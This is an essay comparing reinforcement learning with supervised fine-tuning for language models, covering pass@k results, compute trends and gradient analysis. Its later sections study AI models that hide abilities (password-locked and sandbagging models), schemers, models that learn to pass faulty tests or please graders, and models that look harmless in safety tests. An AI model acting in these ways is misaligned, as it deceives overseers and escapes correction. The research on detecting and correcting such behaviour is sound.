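$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

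Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, the measure gets closer to the share of problems that the model can solve at all.

Suppose a pretrained model solves each of 100 problems 5 percent of the time. Its pass@1 is 5 percent, and its pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, is 56 percent. RL then raises its success rate to 90 percent on half of the problems and reduces it to zero on the other half. Pass@1 rises to 45 percent, and most users would call this a far better model, but pass@16 falls to 50 percent because the model now never solves half of the problems.

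Yue and colleagues (2025) reported a pattern like this in real models. As Shen and colleagues summarize the dispute, Yue's group found that pretrained models matched or beat their RL-trained versions when $k$ was large, and concluded that RL mainly sharpens reasoning the model is already likely to produce. Yuan and colleagues argued instead that RL combines existing skills into new ones. Sun and colleagues saw both, with sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

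A model that guesses can eventually hit on a short numerical answer, so a high pass@k is not always a sign of ability. It is also hard to tell from final answers where in a chain of reasoning the improvement came from. For these reasons, Shen and colleagues used chess, where a program can score every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 if it played the whole solution correctly and 0 if it made any mistake.

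RL consistently raised pass@1. In all but the smallest model tested, pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, much as Yue's group would have predicted. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 percent into the model's top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves that were already likely, more often on hard puzzles, which helps explain why pass@16 didn't improve.

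Shen and colleagues also checked whether RL had only raised the earlier probabilities to some power and rescaled them. That would be the same as sampling at a lower temperature, so developers could have gotten the same benefit without rewards. This rule matched RL's effect only moderately well, and the match varied a lot between positions. The rewards had therefore added information about which moves were right, beyond how popular each move was.

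Even so, success after RL depended heavily on the imitation that came first. The better a model predicted human games, the better it solved puzzles after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 depending on how much RL it had received. RL also made the models consider more alternatives without looking further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves. Because the models were small and the puzzles had known solutions, the results show how RL can bring out a latent ability but not how far the process can go beyond human play.

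Cursor reported a more favorable result at a much larger scale in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Its coding model Composer 2 starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. Both average performance and the best of several attempts improved during RL. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model is learning "new solution paths" and not just using the ones it already knew more often.

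That may be so, but RL would also improve results over several attempts if it only made very rare solutions less rare. Raising the success rate per attempt from 0.1 to 5 percent raises pass@16 from about 2 to 56 percent. A language model gives some probability to any text, so there is no sharp line between an ability that RL created and one that it found. It is more useful to ask whether anyone could have got the solution out of the earlier model with a reasonable amount of computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that for many long software tasks, no amount would have been enough, because RL teaches models to make productive use of much longer reasoning and many more tool calls. People can supply few demonstrations of that because they don't work by writing out a million tokens.

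RL still needs some successes to start from. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that this is why AI companies buy huge quantities of expert work. For each skill, hundreds of specialists write example answers, grading criteria and explanations of their reasoning. If Patel is right, greater use of RL has so far increased the demand for human demonstrations rather than replacing them. It is unclear whether this will continue in fields where the specialists themselves have no answer.

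### What fine-tuning on worked reasoning can do

Some of the evidence that supervised fine-tuning memorizes while RL generalizes came from stopping the fine-tuning too early, according to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026). That claim is another common reason for thinking RL is indispensable. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model was much better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere and had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it had also improved on programming and science questions, although the training set contained neither.

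The type of data made a big difference, as these percentage scores for the same model show.

| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| The same answers without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| NuminaMath, a set with lower-quality solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 |
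| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

Training on Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, also helped the model with graduate-level science. This suggests that the model was learning habits such as checking its work and backtracking when an approach fails. It is also a reason to doubt that the benefits of training on one subject must be as narrow as Ord fears, at least when the starting model is capable. Weaker models given the same reasoning mostly copied its length.

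Models trained on long reasoning also became more willing to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after justifying the answer in their reasoning as educational. The effect was much smaller when the training data left out the reasoning.

These experiments undermine the idea that only RL generalizes, but they are weaker evidence against the premise that going beyond the best available source requires outcome rewards. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions used as demonstrations, and a program removed those with wrong answers, so the demonstrations were selected by an outcome check. Solutions from DeepSeek-R1 worked about as well, but DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned to reason through large-scale RL. Ren and colleagues showed that supervised training can pass such abilities on to another model and spread them across subjects, but not that it could have produced them in the first place.

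### How much computation developers spend on RL

RL's share of training has grown. Epoch AI says that it was still a small part of the total cost of training OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. In February 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reported that the company had scaled up RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training (everything after pretraining) had used more computation than pretraining had. Performance on Cursor's own coding problems was still rising, and improved most on the hardest ones.

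For its successor, Composer 2, the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computation, Cursor's Lee Robinson said, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The rest included both RL and the further pretraining on a large collection of code that Cursor did before it. In a trial on a smaller model, more of this pretraining led to higher rewards in the RL that followed.

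Estimates of how much computation the largest developers use for RL come mainly from outsiders. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduces one from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. In it, pretraining falls from 67 percent of their computation at the start of 2024 to 7 percent at the end of 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5 to 55 percent. The later quarters are projections, and neither company disclosed these shares. OpenAI published a chart of o1's performance against training computation but, as Epoch AI notes, removed the numbers from the computation axis. The leading laboratories don't usually publish how many tokens they use for each RL attempt either, so Ord had to guess.

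SemiAnalysis also claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress at OpenAI came entirely from post-training. The data company Scale AI says that most of its work now involves RL (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*), though it sells that work and so has a commercial interest in the claim.

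RL can take up a large share of training computation without accounting for an equally large share of what the model learns. Most of the computation in RL goes into generating attempts, which have become very long. Lambert cites figures from Microsoft AI in which the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Using models to grade other models' answers adds more computation. RL also uses hardware less efficiently. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves only 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak speed, against 15 to 35 percent for pretraining, so the same number of operations can easily take twice as many chip-hours. RL's share of training will therefore look larger when measured in dollars or chip-hours than in operations.

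### Reasons to use more RL that have nothing to do with human limits

Developers might be spending more on RL just because it has become the most efficient way to improve a model, not because they had run out of demonstrations good enough to learn from. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best share of computation for RL rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total computation for a 20-million-parameter model grew, even though the models were far below the limits of human chess. More pretraining had begun to bring smaller improvements, so additional computation improved the model more when it was used for RL.

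The trend might not continue, either. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical version of the whole training process and finds that the best share of computation for RL first rises with the total budget and then falls. In that model, supervised fine-tuning makes the best use of computation when its targets contain no errors, and loses its advantage as errors increase. This suggests a milder version of the second premise that seems easier to defend: experts' answers gradually become less reliable as problems get harder, so RL becomes a relatively better use of computation well before it is the only option.

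The amount of computation RL requires could also limit how much developers rely on it. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that developers need about 10,000 times as much RL to get the same improvement as letting a model use 100 times as much computation on each answer. He concludes that RL grew so fast only because it started from almost nothing, and that further increases on this scale will soon be impractical. Epoch AI warns against relying on that figure, which comes from a few points on charts with unlabeled axes. It adds that better algorithms and training tasks have probably made RL more efficient since then.

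Cursor's plans don't suggest that it considers imitation exhausted. In May 2026 it said that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation. For Composer 2.5, Cursor ran short of difficult problems before it ran short of rewards. The model was solving most of its training tasks, so the company created 25 times as many synthetic ones as it had for Composer 2. For some of these, an agent deleted a feature from a working program, and the model had to restore it so that the original tests passed. Someone had already written each of those features, so the rewards were useful on tasks that people can do, where demonstrations were available in principle and RL was simply more convenient.

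### The mathematical results of 2026

The clearest cases of AI doing what no human could have demonstrated come from mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

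These results don't establish the second premise, even though mathematics is the field where outcome rewards work best, because a finished proof doesn't show what training made it possible. RL on checkable problems may have been decisive, or it may have added little more than persistence to a model that already had broad knowledge from pretraining. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how the same pretrained models performed with less RL or none.

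People can also get more out of a model than it can do in one attempt. If a model finds a proof once in a thousand attempts, 5,000 attempts have a more than 99 percent chance of producing at least one, and a proof checker can identify it. The discovery then depends on an outcome check that played no part in training. Alpöge also guided Claude's approach for much of the work, which is closer to a person working with an AI assistant than to a model working alone.

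A direct test of whether ability beyond the human range depends on outcome rewards would train two copies of the same strong pretrained model. One would learn by RL from a proof checker. The other would learn only from sources without such a check, such as critiques, hints and answers that people had worked out with AI help. Both would then attempt problems that nobody had solved. If the second copy did as well as the first, developers could choose how much to rely on outcome rewards, weighing their convenience against how well they correct a model.

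## How strongly demonstrations and rewards correct a model's behavior

The third premise is that outcome rewards correct a model less reliably than supervised targets do. This is most plausible when "correct" means making the model behave as wanted on the training inputs. Even then, the difference depends heavily on how often the model already behaves well, because a reward can reinforce a behavior only after the model produces it, while a demonstration can teach one that the model almost never produces.

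### A model with two actions

Consider a model that can only choose between a worse action A and a better action B. A single number $z$, called a logit, sets its probability $e$ of choosing B:

$$e = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-z)}$$

Raising $z$ slightly changes $e$ at the rate $e(1-e)$. A demonstration of B has a loss of $-\ln e$, so supervised training pushes $z$ upward with strength

$$\frac{d}{dz}\ln e = \frac{1}{e}\cdot e(1-e) = 1-e$$

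In RL, if the two actions earn average rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the expected push is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\big[e\,r_B + (1-e)\,r_A\big] = e(1-e)(r_B - r_A)$$

Suppose the model chooses B once in 10,000 times and B earns 1 more than A. The supervised push is then almost 1 and the RL push is about 0.0001. The demonstration pushes 10,000 times harder because every demonstration contains B, while the model's own attempts hardly ever do. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive the same relation for language models. The supervised gradient equals a policy gradient in which only an exact copy of the expert's answer earns a reward, and that reward is divided by the probability the model gave to the answer.

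RL's small average push is also uneven. If the model makes attempts in groups of 64, about 99.4 percent of the groups ($0.9999^{64}$) contain no B. Every attempt in such a group earns the same reward, so the rewards don't favor B. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of problems where this happens the "dead zone". It was large among the paper's hard problems, of which ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 percent within 16 attempts.

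| Probability of B | Supervised push | Expected RL push | Groups of 64 with no contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 99.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | almost none |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 53% |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 99.4% |

The bottom rows are much less favorable to demonstrations. If the model already behaves well 99.99 percent of the time, it learns almost nothing from a demonstration of good behavior, and the pushes from demonstrations and RL are equally weak. RL even has an advantage here, because developers can make the penalty for a lapse as large as they like. A penalty of 1,000 would raise the expected push to 0.1, provided the grader noticed the lapse, although very few groups would contain one. Demonstrations are therefore far better than RL at bringing out rare good behavior, but not at removing rare bad behavior, such as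 misbehavior that occurs only when the model sees an unusual opportunity.

### Slow starts and sudden jumps

The factor of 10,000 overstates the difference in training time, because RL's small pushes make B more common, which gives RL more successes to reinforce. If each update moves $z$ by exactly the expected push, raising the probability of B from 0.0001 to one half takes about 10 updates with demonstrations and about 10,000 with RL, or about 1,000 times as many. RL's first 5,000 updates raise the probability only to 0.0002, and the next 4,000 raise it to 0.001. The last 1,000 or so raise it to one half.

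During RL training, a model's success rate can stay nearly flat and then jump. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports this pattern in models of 4 billion and 14 billion parameters as they learned programming puzzles, and in the smaller one as it learned to write simulations of bouncing balls. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that something similar happens in a simplified model that learns longer and longer tasks. It adds that the few rewards during the flat period may come mostly from lucky guesses, where the model reaches the right answer despite making mistakes, and these teach it very little. So if a short RL run fails to change a behavior, a longer one may still succeed, but developers can't easily tell from the rewards whether it will.

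*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this contrast. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward across a model's outputs, then in a simplified setting with linear models RL needs time of at least order $1/\sigma^2$, while supervised training needs only order $\ln(1/\sigma)$. In the two-action example $\sigma^2$ is about 0.0001, which gives the 10,000 updates. Razin and colleagues mention that the problem can arise when developers try to reverse a model's existing behavior. Nearly all of the model's outputs then earn about the same low reward, so $\sigma$ is small.

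Bad luck in sampling doesn't fully explain this. Razin and colleagues also ran classification experiments with so few possible labels that they could calculate the exact average gradient instead of estimating it from attempts. RL was still extremely slow to teach labels that earlier training had made unlikely, while supervised training taught them quickly.

On a reading-comprehension task, RL alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, and raising the learning rate by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 made the result worse. Supervised training followed by RL reached 0.54. On some tasks, a supervised phase with only 1 percent of the labeled examples and 40 percent of the usual steps gave 96 percent of the reward that a full one did. A few demonstrations, if developers can get them, can thus make a behavior common enough for RL to reinforce.

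### Getting more from a rare success

RL responds weakly to rare successes partly because of the objective chosen for it. Ordinary RL maximizes the average success rate, so going from 50 to 51 percent on one problem counts 100 times as much as going from one success in 10,000 to two in 10,000. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximizing an approximation to the logarithm of the success rate, so that any doubling counts about equally. The method divides each problem's update by the fraction of attempts at that problem that succeeded.

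In the two-action example, a group of 64 with a single B would then push $z$ by about 0.98, compared with 0.015 under ordinary RL, which is almost as strong as a demonstration's push. But 99.4 percent of groups contain no B and contribute nothing, so the average push is about 63 times stronger than ordinary RL's but about 160 times weaker than a demonstration's. In experiments on mathematics, where a perfect checker could pick out any correct attempt, models trained this way did as well as GRPO-trained models with as little as a twentieth of the attempts.

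*Max Out GRPO Signal* deals with the empty groups by giving the model the start of a correct solution and asking it to finish. A controller adjusts how much to reveal so that the model succeeds at a useful rate, and this made many problems in the dead zone learnable. The method combines demonstrations with rewards because it needs a correct solution, so it can't help with a conjecture that nobody has proved.

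### When two behaviors earn nearly the same reward

RL also corrects weakly when two behaviors are both common but almost equally successful. Suppose one habit leads to success 50 percent of the time and another 49 percent. If the model makes $n$ attempts with each, the standard error of the difference between the measured success rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.49 \times 0.51}{n}}$$

The true difference of one percentage point reaches two standard errors only when $n$ is about 20,000. If the model uses each habit half the time, RL's expected push toward the better one is 0.0025. If the better habit is visible in the text, a demonstration's push toward it is 0.5, which is 200 times as strong.

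But the difference can affect training before it is detectable. Each attempt moves the logit a little, and the effects of noise mostly cancel while the effects of the real difference accumulate. After 40,000 attempts, with each habit appearing in half of them, the accumulated effect of the difference would be about twice the typical size of the accumulated noise. Even academic experiments reach that scale. One RL run in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used about 138,000 attempts.

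The number of attempts required grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a difference of a tenth of a percentage point would take about two million attempts with each habit. A habit that affects only one task in 1,000 would also come up rarely, about 138 times in the run by Hou and colleagues. As an example of slack, if scheming lowered a model's success rate by a tenth of a point, a run of that size would exert some average pressure against it, but chance could easily favor it instead.

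### How much information each token carries

The two methods also differ in how much information they give a model. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits during most of pretraining, while a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per attempt. By 2025, an attempt at a hard reasoning problem often took more than 10,000 tokens, and Ord guesses that an attempt at a long software task took about a million. By these estimates, RL gives a model less than one bit per 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens. As a rough check on the pretraining figure, Ord compares GPT-4's approximate size with its training data and finds that its parameters could store about 3 bits per training token.

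Even one bit per attempt is generous, because it assumes that the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of $e$, the result of an attempt gives

$$-e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits on average. That is 0.08 bits at a success rate of 99 percent and only about 0.0015 bits at one in 10,000.

Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Developers can raise the limit for RL by giving partial credit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded nearly always helps, but the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of little use.

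This last caveat is important for safety. A demonstration of the leap-year function contains information about where the programmer put spaces and whether the century rule came first, and some of the training goes into learning these details. Similarly, a model could learn every word of an honest answer without honesty becoming one of its aims. Because the extra information may only be about wording, a signal with thousands of times as many bits doesn't necessarily give developers thousands of times as much control over a model's aims.

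Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* how misleading the number of bits can be. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics but allowed training to adjust only 13 numbers. RL raised its accuracy from 76 to 91 percent, while supervised training on worked answers raised it to 83. With 120 adjustable numbers, RL reached 95 percent and supervised training 84.

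Morris and colleagues suggest that a demonstration doesn't show which of its features matter, so a model learning from it has to store the irrelevant ones too. In RL, useful features tend to occur in rewarded attempts, and the others average out over more attempts. RL's advantage was specific to very small updates, and supervised training did best with at least a million adjustable parameters. The model could also solve three-quarters of the problems before training, so RL had many successes to reinforce.

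### Models trained to hide an ability

Researchers can directly test how well training forces behavior by building a model with an ability it doesn't normally show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of about seven billion parameters to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the stronger performance by training the models further without the password. The tasks were writing code, solving math problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

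On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred, possibly because its one-letter answers give a model less to learn from and are easier to memorize. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and training sometimes unlocked abilities that the researchers had hidden behind a different password.

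Weaker demonstrations restored less performance, however many were used. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a less capable model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own performance with the password. Even good reference explanations of faulty code did not fully restore performance on that task. The hidden ability had come from preference-based training, which had worked better than imitating those explanations, and the model probably couldn't copy them well. If the argument about superhuman models is right, demonstrations will fall short for those models in a similar way.

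Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training without good demonstrations, using only a check on whether each answer was correct. Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden ability on the two coding tasks, as did a method that repeatedly trains a model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones. Both did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that almost never solved a problem. When the locked model had learned to produce random tokens instead, it showed no good behavior to reinforce. Adding mediocre demonstrations to the rewards often produced high scores sooner than rewards alone. These results fit the two-action model, in which rewards work well once the better action is reasonably common.

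The results probably make correction look easier than it would be with a real schemer. The locked models had practiced the good behavior with the password, which may have made it easier to recover. In a toy version of the experiment, models trained from the start to hide the ability needed two to four times as many demonstrations. RL would also be less effective against a model that deliberately avoided trying its best behavior, since training can't reinforce what the model never does. In a post about the paper, Roger and Greenblatt add that a schemer might be able to influence how it generalizes from training, which a password-locked model has no reason to do. They still expected good demonstrations to work efficiently on schemers built like current language models, though perhaps without changing the schemers' motives.

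Later work has mostly supported the finding about demonstrations. In 2025 Felix Hofstätter and colleagues hid abilities more thoroughly with circuit-breaking, which alters a model's internal representations as well as its answers. Prompting could still recover the abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on programming tasks only further training worked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team built five models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team tried to identify them. Training consistently brought out the hidden performance, while prompting was unreliable. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely used method and a strong one that needs only a few correct demonstrations.

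### How many solutions each signal allows

Feedback at every step may also leave a model less room to find an unintended solution. An answer in an online forum discussion of RL's dangers gives the example of a simulated two-legged walker that has to climb a mountain 15 kilometers away. If the walker gets a reward only at the top, any way of getting there counts, including exploiting a flaw in the physics simulation that flings it across the landscape. If every slight misplacement of a toe affects the reward, the walker will probably learn something close to the gait its designers intended.

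The leap-year task shows how much freedom a sparse reward can leave. For the 200 years from 1900 to 2099, $2^{197}$ ways of assigning True and False pass all three tests, and only one of them is right, whereas a demonstration singles out one line of code. In practice, a model rarely tries most of the wrong functions, because pretraining has made simple and sensible programs far more likely.

The forum answer similarly concedes that a walker that started out moving at random would almost never reach the mountaintop, so training on that reward alone would fail. Practical RL depends on extra guidance, such as a model that already contains a lot of information about the world, and this guidance also makes its solutions more predictable. The answer concludes that the added uncertainty usually doesn't justify avoiding RL altogether, and that developers should look at how much freedom a particular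 method leaves. Another participant replied that a system can have enough structure to learn and still surprise its designers. For instance, the game-playing program MuZero learns strategies that nobody could predict by reading its code.

Dense rewards narrow the solutions toward those the rewards favor, even if better ones exist. If the designers were wrong about how a two-legged machine should walk, rewarding every toe position would reliably produce a bad gait.

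### The cost of a strong push

The large push that makes demonstrations effective at changing behavior can also damage a model. When an expert's answer contains a token to which the model assigned a very low probability, that token dominates the update, even if it is just unusual phrasing. To address this, Wu and colleagues tested multiplying each token's loss by the probability the model already assigns to it. In the two-action example, this reduces the supervised push from $1-e$ to $e(1-e)$, which equals the RL push for a reward difference of 1.

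In one experiment, researchers trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100,000 worked solutions. Ordinary supervised training raised its average score on five tests from 15.9 to 18.0, while a modified version that made weaker corrections raised it to 31.6. On one set of olympiad problems, ordinary training lowered the score from 15.9 to 12.6, while the modified version raised it to 27.1. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) also gives evidence that supervised training changes a model more than it needs to. Randomly discarding some of the parameter changes made little difference to performance after supervised training, but clearly reduced it after RL.

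The remedy would work poorly on a model that was hiding an ability. If the model gave the right answer a probability of one in 10,000, multiplying by that probability would remove nearly all of the push that makes demonstrations useful. Developers may therefore want a strong push to change a persistent behavior and a gentle one to improve a model that is already cooperating.

### Mistakes that demonstrations do not cover

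In a long task, an imitator that drifts after an early mistake can get many later steps wrong. Suppose a model imitating an expert has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step task. It has a 63 percent chance of making at least one. If it then cannot recover and gets every later step wrong, it will average about 37 bad steps per attempt, compared with one if it could recover immediately. More demonstrations of perfect work would make the first mistake less likely but would never show the model how to recover.

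In RL, attempts that recover from a mistake receive more reward than attempts that don't, so training can correct the model in the situations where it makes mistakes. This is an advantage over demonstrations in long tasks, and probably part of the reason RL often generalizes better. It depends on the grader distinguishing the two kinds of attempts, and on the model sometimes recovering by itself.

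Hou and colleagues studied how much of RL's advantage comes from the text a model trains on. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of task, including science questions and planning. RL raised its average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct answer per problem matched RL in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks. Training on answers from an RL-trained copy of the same model led to better results on the other tasks than training on answers from a larger, stronger model. The copy's answers were presumably closer to what the original model would have written.

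But RL had trained on eight attempts per problem instead of one. When Hou and colleagues gave supervised training as many attempts as RL had used, including about 98,000 with wrong final answers, it generalized about as well as RL. The wrong attempts may have helped because many of their intermediate steps were correct. Supervised training did better than RL when 90 percent of the attempts came from the RL-trained copy and 10 percent from the larger model.

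Supervised training can therefore match RL's generalization if it uses enough text similar to what the model itself writes. But most of the text in the best mixture came from a model already trained with outcome rewards.

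## What reinforcement learning does to a model's aims

Training can change a model's behavior without changing its aims, or make its aims worse while its behavior still looks good. Which is the bigger worry with RL depends on slack, the shortfall in reward that training leaves uncorrected. If RL leaves a lot of slack, many aims survive, including good ones that earlier training instilled and bad ones that nobody noticed. With very little slack, only the aims that earn the most reward survive, and where graders make mistakes, the most rewarding aim may be to please the grader.

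Suppose a model attempts coding tasks from one of two motives: to write code that works, or to pass the tests. Both motives produce the same code except on 2 percent of tasks, where the tests are wrong and only an attempt aimed at the tests will pass. Aiming at the tests therefore earns 0.02 more reward on average. If that motive initially drives 1 percent of attempts, and each RL update changes its logit by the expected amount, it drives only 1.1 percent of attempts after 500 updates but half of them after about 5,400.

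The model's motives thus change little in a short run and a great deal in a long one. Developers can counter a bad aim that survives because of slack by training for longer or adding situations in which the aim reduces reward. If RL favors the aim, however, longer training makes the problem worse, and developers have to fix the tests. Less slack would make the result more predictable, as Carlsmith hoped, but in this case the model would predictably end up caring about passing tests.

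### Which motives reward favors

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model (2025) applies this reasoning to motives in general. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, summarizes the model as predicting that a pattern of thought that correlates with high reward becomes more common during RL. This can happen even if developers did not intend the pattern and cannot see it.

Several very different motives could correlate with reward. A model might want to do its tasks well, want reward for its own sake, or want power later and play along for now. Where these motives lead to the same actions, the outcome depends heavily on which was most common before RL began, as in Geodesic's toy model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might want each of its actions to be reinforced, or want to be deployed whether or not it gets reward. A model that wanted deployment would have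 a reason to look harmless in a safety test even if the test had no effect on its reward.

RL doesn't have to produce any of these motives. In principle, a model could memorize a good action for every training situation without any concept of reward. This raises the question of when training would favor explicit thinking about reward over simpler habits.

### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

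*Physics of RL* tries to answer this with a toy model. It divides the attempts in each training environment into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The average reward in environment $i$ is

$$R_i = p_i u_i + (1-p_i) v_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attempts that reason about reward, $u_i$ is the average reward of those attempts, and $v_i$ is the average reward of the rest. RL raises $p_i$ whenever $u_i$ is greater than $v_i$. It also makes the model better at both kinds of attempt, but improves each kind faster the more often the model makes it.

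In a single environment, a model tends to learn ordinary habits before it learns to reason about the grader. A model that practices date problems, for example, may learn to check for century years long before it starts to reason about what the grader checks. Once that habit earns full reward, reasoning about the grader can't increase the reward.

Training in many different environments can shift the balance toward reward-seeking, because asking what the grader rewards may help in all of them, whereas checking for century years is useless in a chess program. If what the model learns about reward-seeking carries over between environments, each one reinforces it. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes to prevail, and the relation is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

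A rough calculation shows where such a line can come from. Let $p_0$ be the starting share of reward-seeking attempts and $g$ their advantage in reward. With $N$ environments and full transfer, reward-seeking takes about $1/(N g p_0)$ updates to become common. Suppose the local habits don't transfer at all and need $\tau$ updates to close the gap. Reward-seeking then wins if

$$N > \frac{1}{g\,p_0\,\tau}$$

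If the advantage is 0.2 and the habits take 1,000 updates, 50 environments are enough when the starting share is one in 10,000, and 500 are needed when it is one in 100,000.

This is a problem for developers, because varying the training situations is also the standard way to correct a mistaken aim. Carlsmith's gold cupcake would expose a model that pursues gold instead of coins. But a reward-seeker would work out that the grader rewards coins and leave the cupcake alone, so the new situation would not correct its reward-seeking and might even favor it.

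The conclusion depends on assumptions that the post says may be unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not improve attempts that reason about reward. One commenter thought that aims specific to a situation might make the best strategies easier to find and learn. Another objected that the model ignores the network capacity that skills take up. If reward-seeking only works on top of local skill, a network may do better to use that capacity for more local skill. Arithmetic also transfers, as reasoning about reward does, and it isn't a concern if RL encourages arithmetic. *Physics of RL* proposes testing the theory on language models in which researchers can set the advantage, the starting share and the amount of transfer.

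### Traits that spread without being rewarded

Animal breeders know that selecting for one trait often brings others with it. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the same mathematics describes RL. Let $s_t$ be a score for how much of some trait an attempt shows at step $t$, and $T_t$ the average score. Let $\omega_t$ be the factor by which the next update multiplies the attempt's probability. Then

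$$\Delta T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t) + \mathbb{E}[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t]$$

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The first term is positive if attempts that show the trait tend to become more likely. The second term covers changes in the trait score of the same attempt. It is zero for traits visible in the text, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It may not be zero for traits measured from activity inside the network, since training can change how the network represents them.

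Suppose half of a model's attempts succeed, and an update makes each success 1.2 times as likely and each failure 0.8 times as likely. If 40 percent of the successes and 20 percent of the failures sound overconfident, the update raises the overall share of overconfident attempts from 30 percent to 32 percent (0.5 × 1.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though the grader doesn't score tone.

To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included another person's suggested answer, and only correct answers earned reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, it ignored them. Estimates from the Price equation came within 0.033 of the measured change.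 In a second experiment, the equation also closely tracked features inside a network. Features that correlated with reward at the start generally became more active over the first few updates and then leveled off.

Following the suggestions is a slightly odd example of hitchhiking, because it does help a weak model earn reward when the source is usually right. But that makes the experiment more relevant to aims, because the model learned a rule that worked in training and kept following it when it led to wrong answers.

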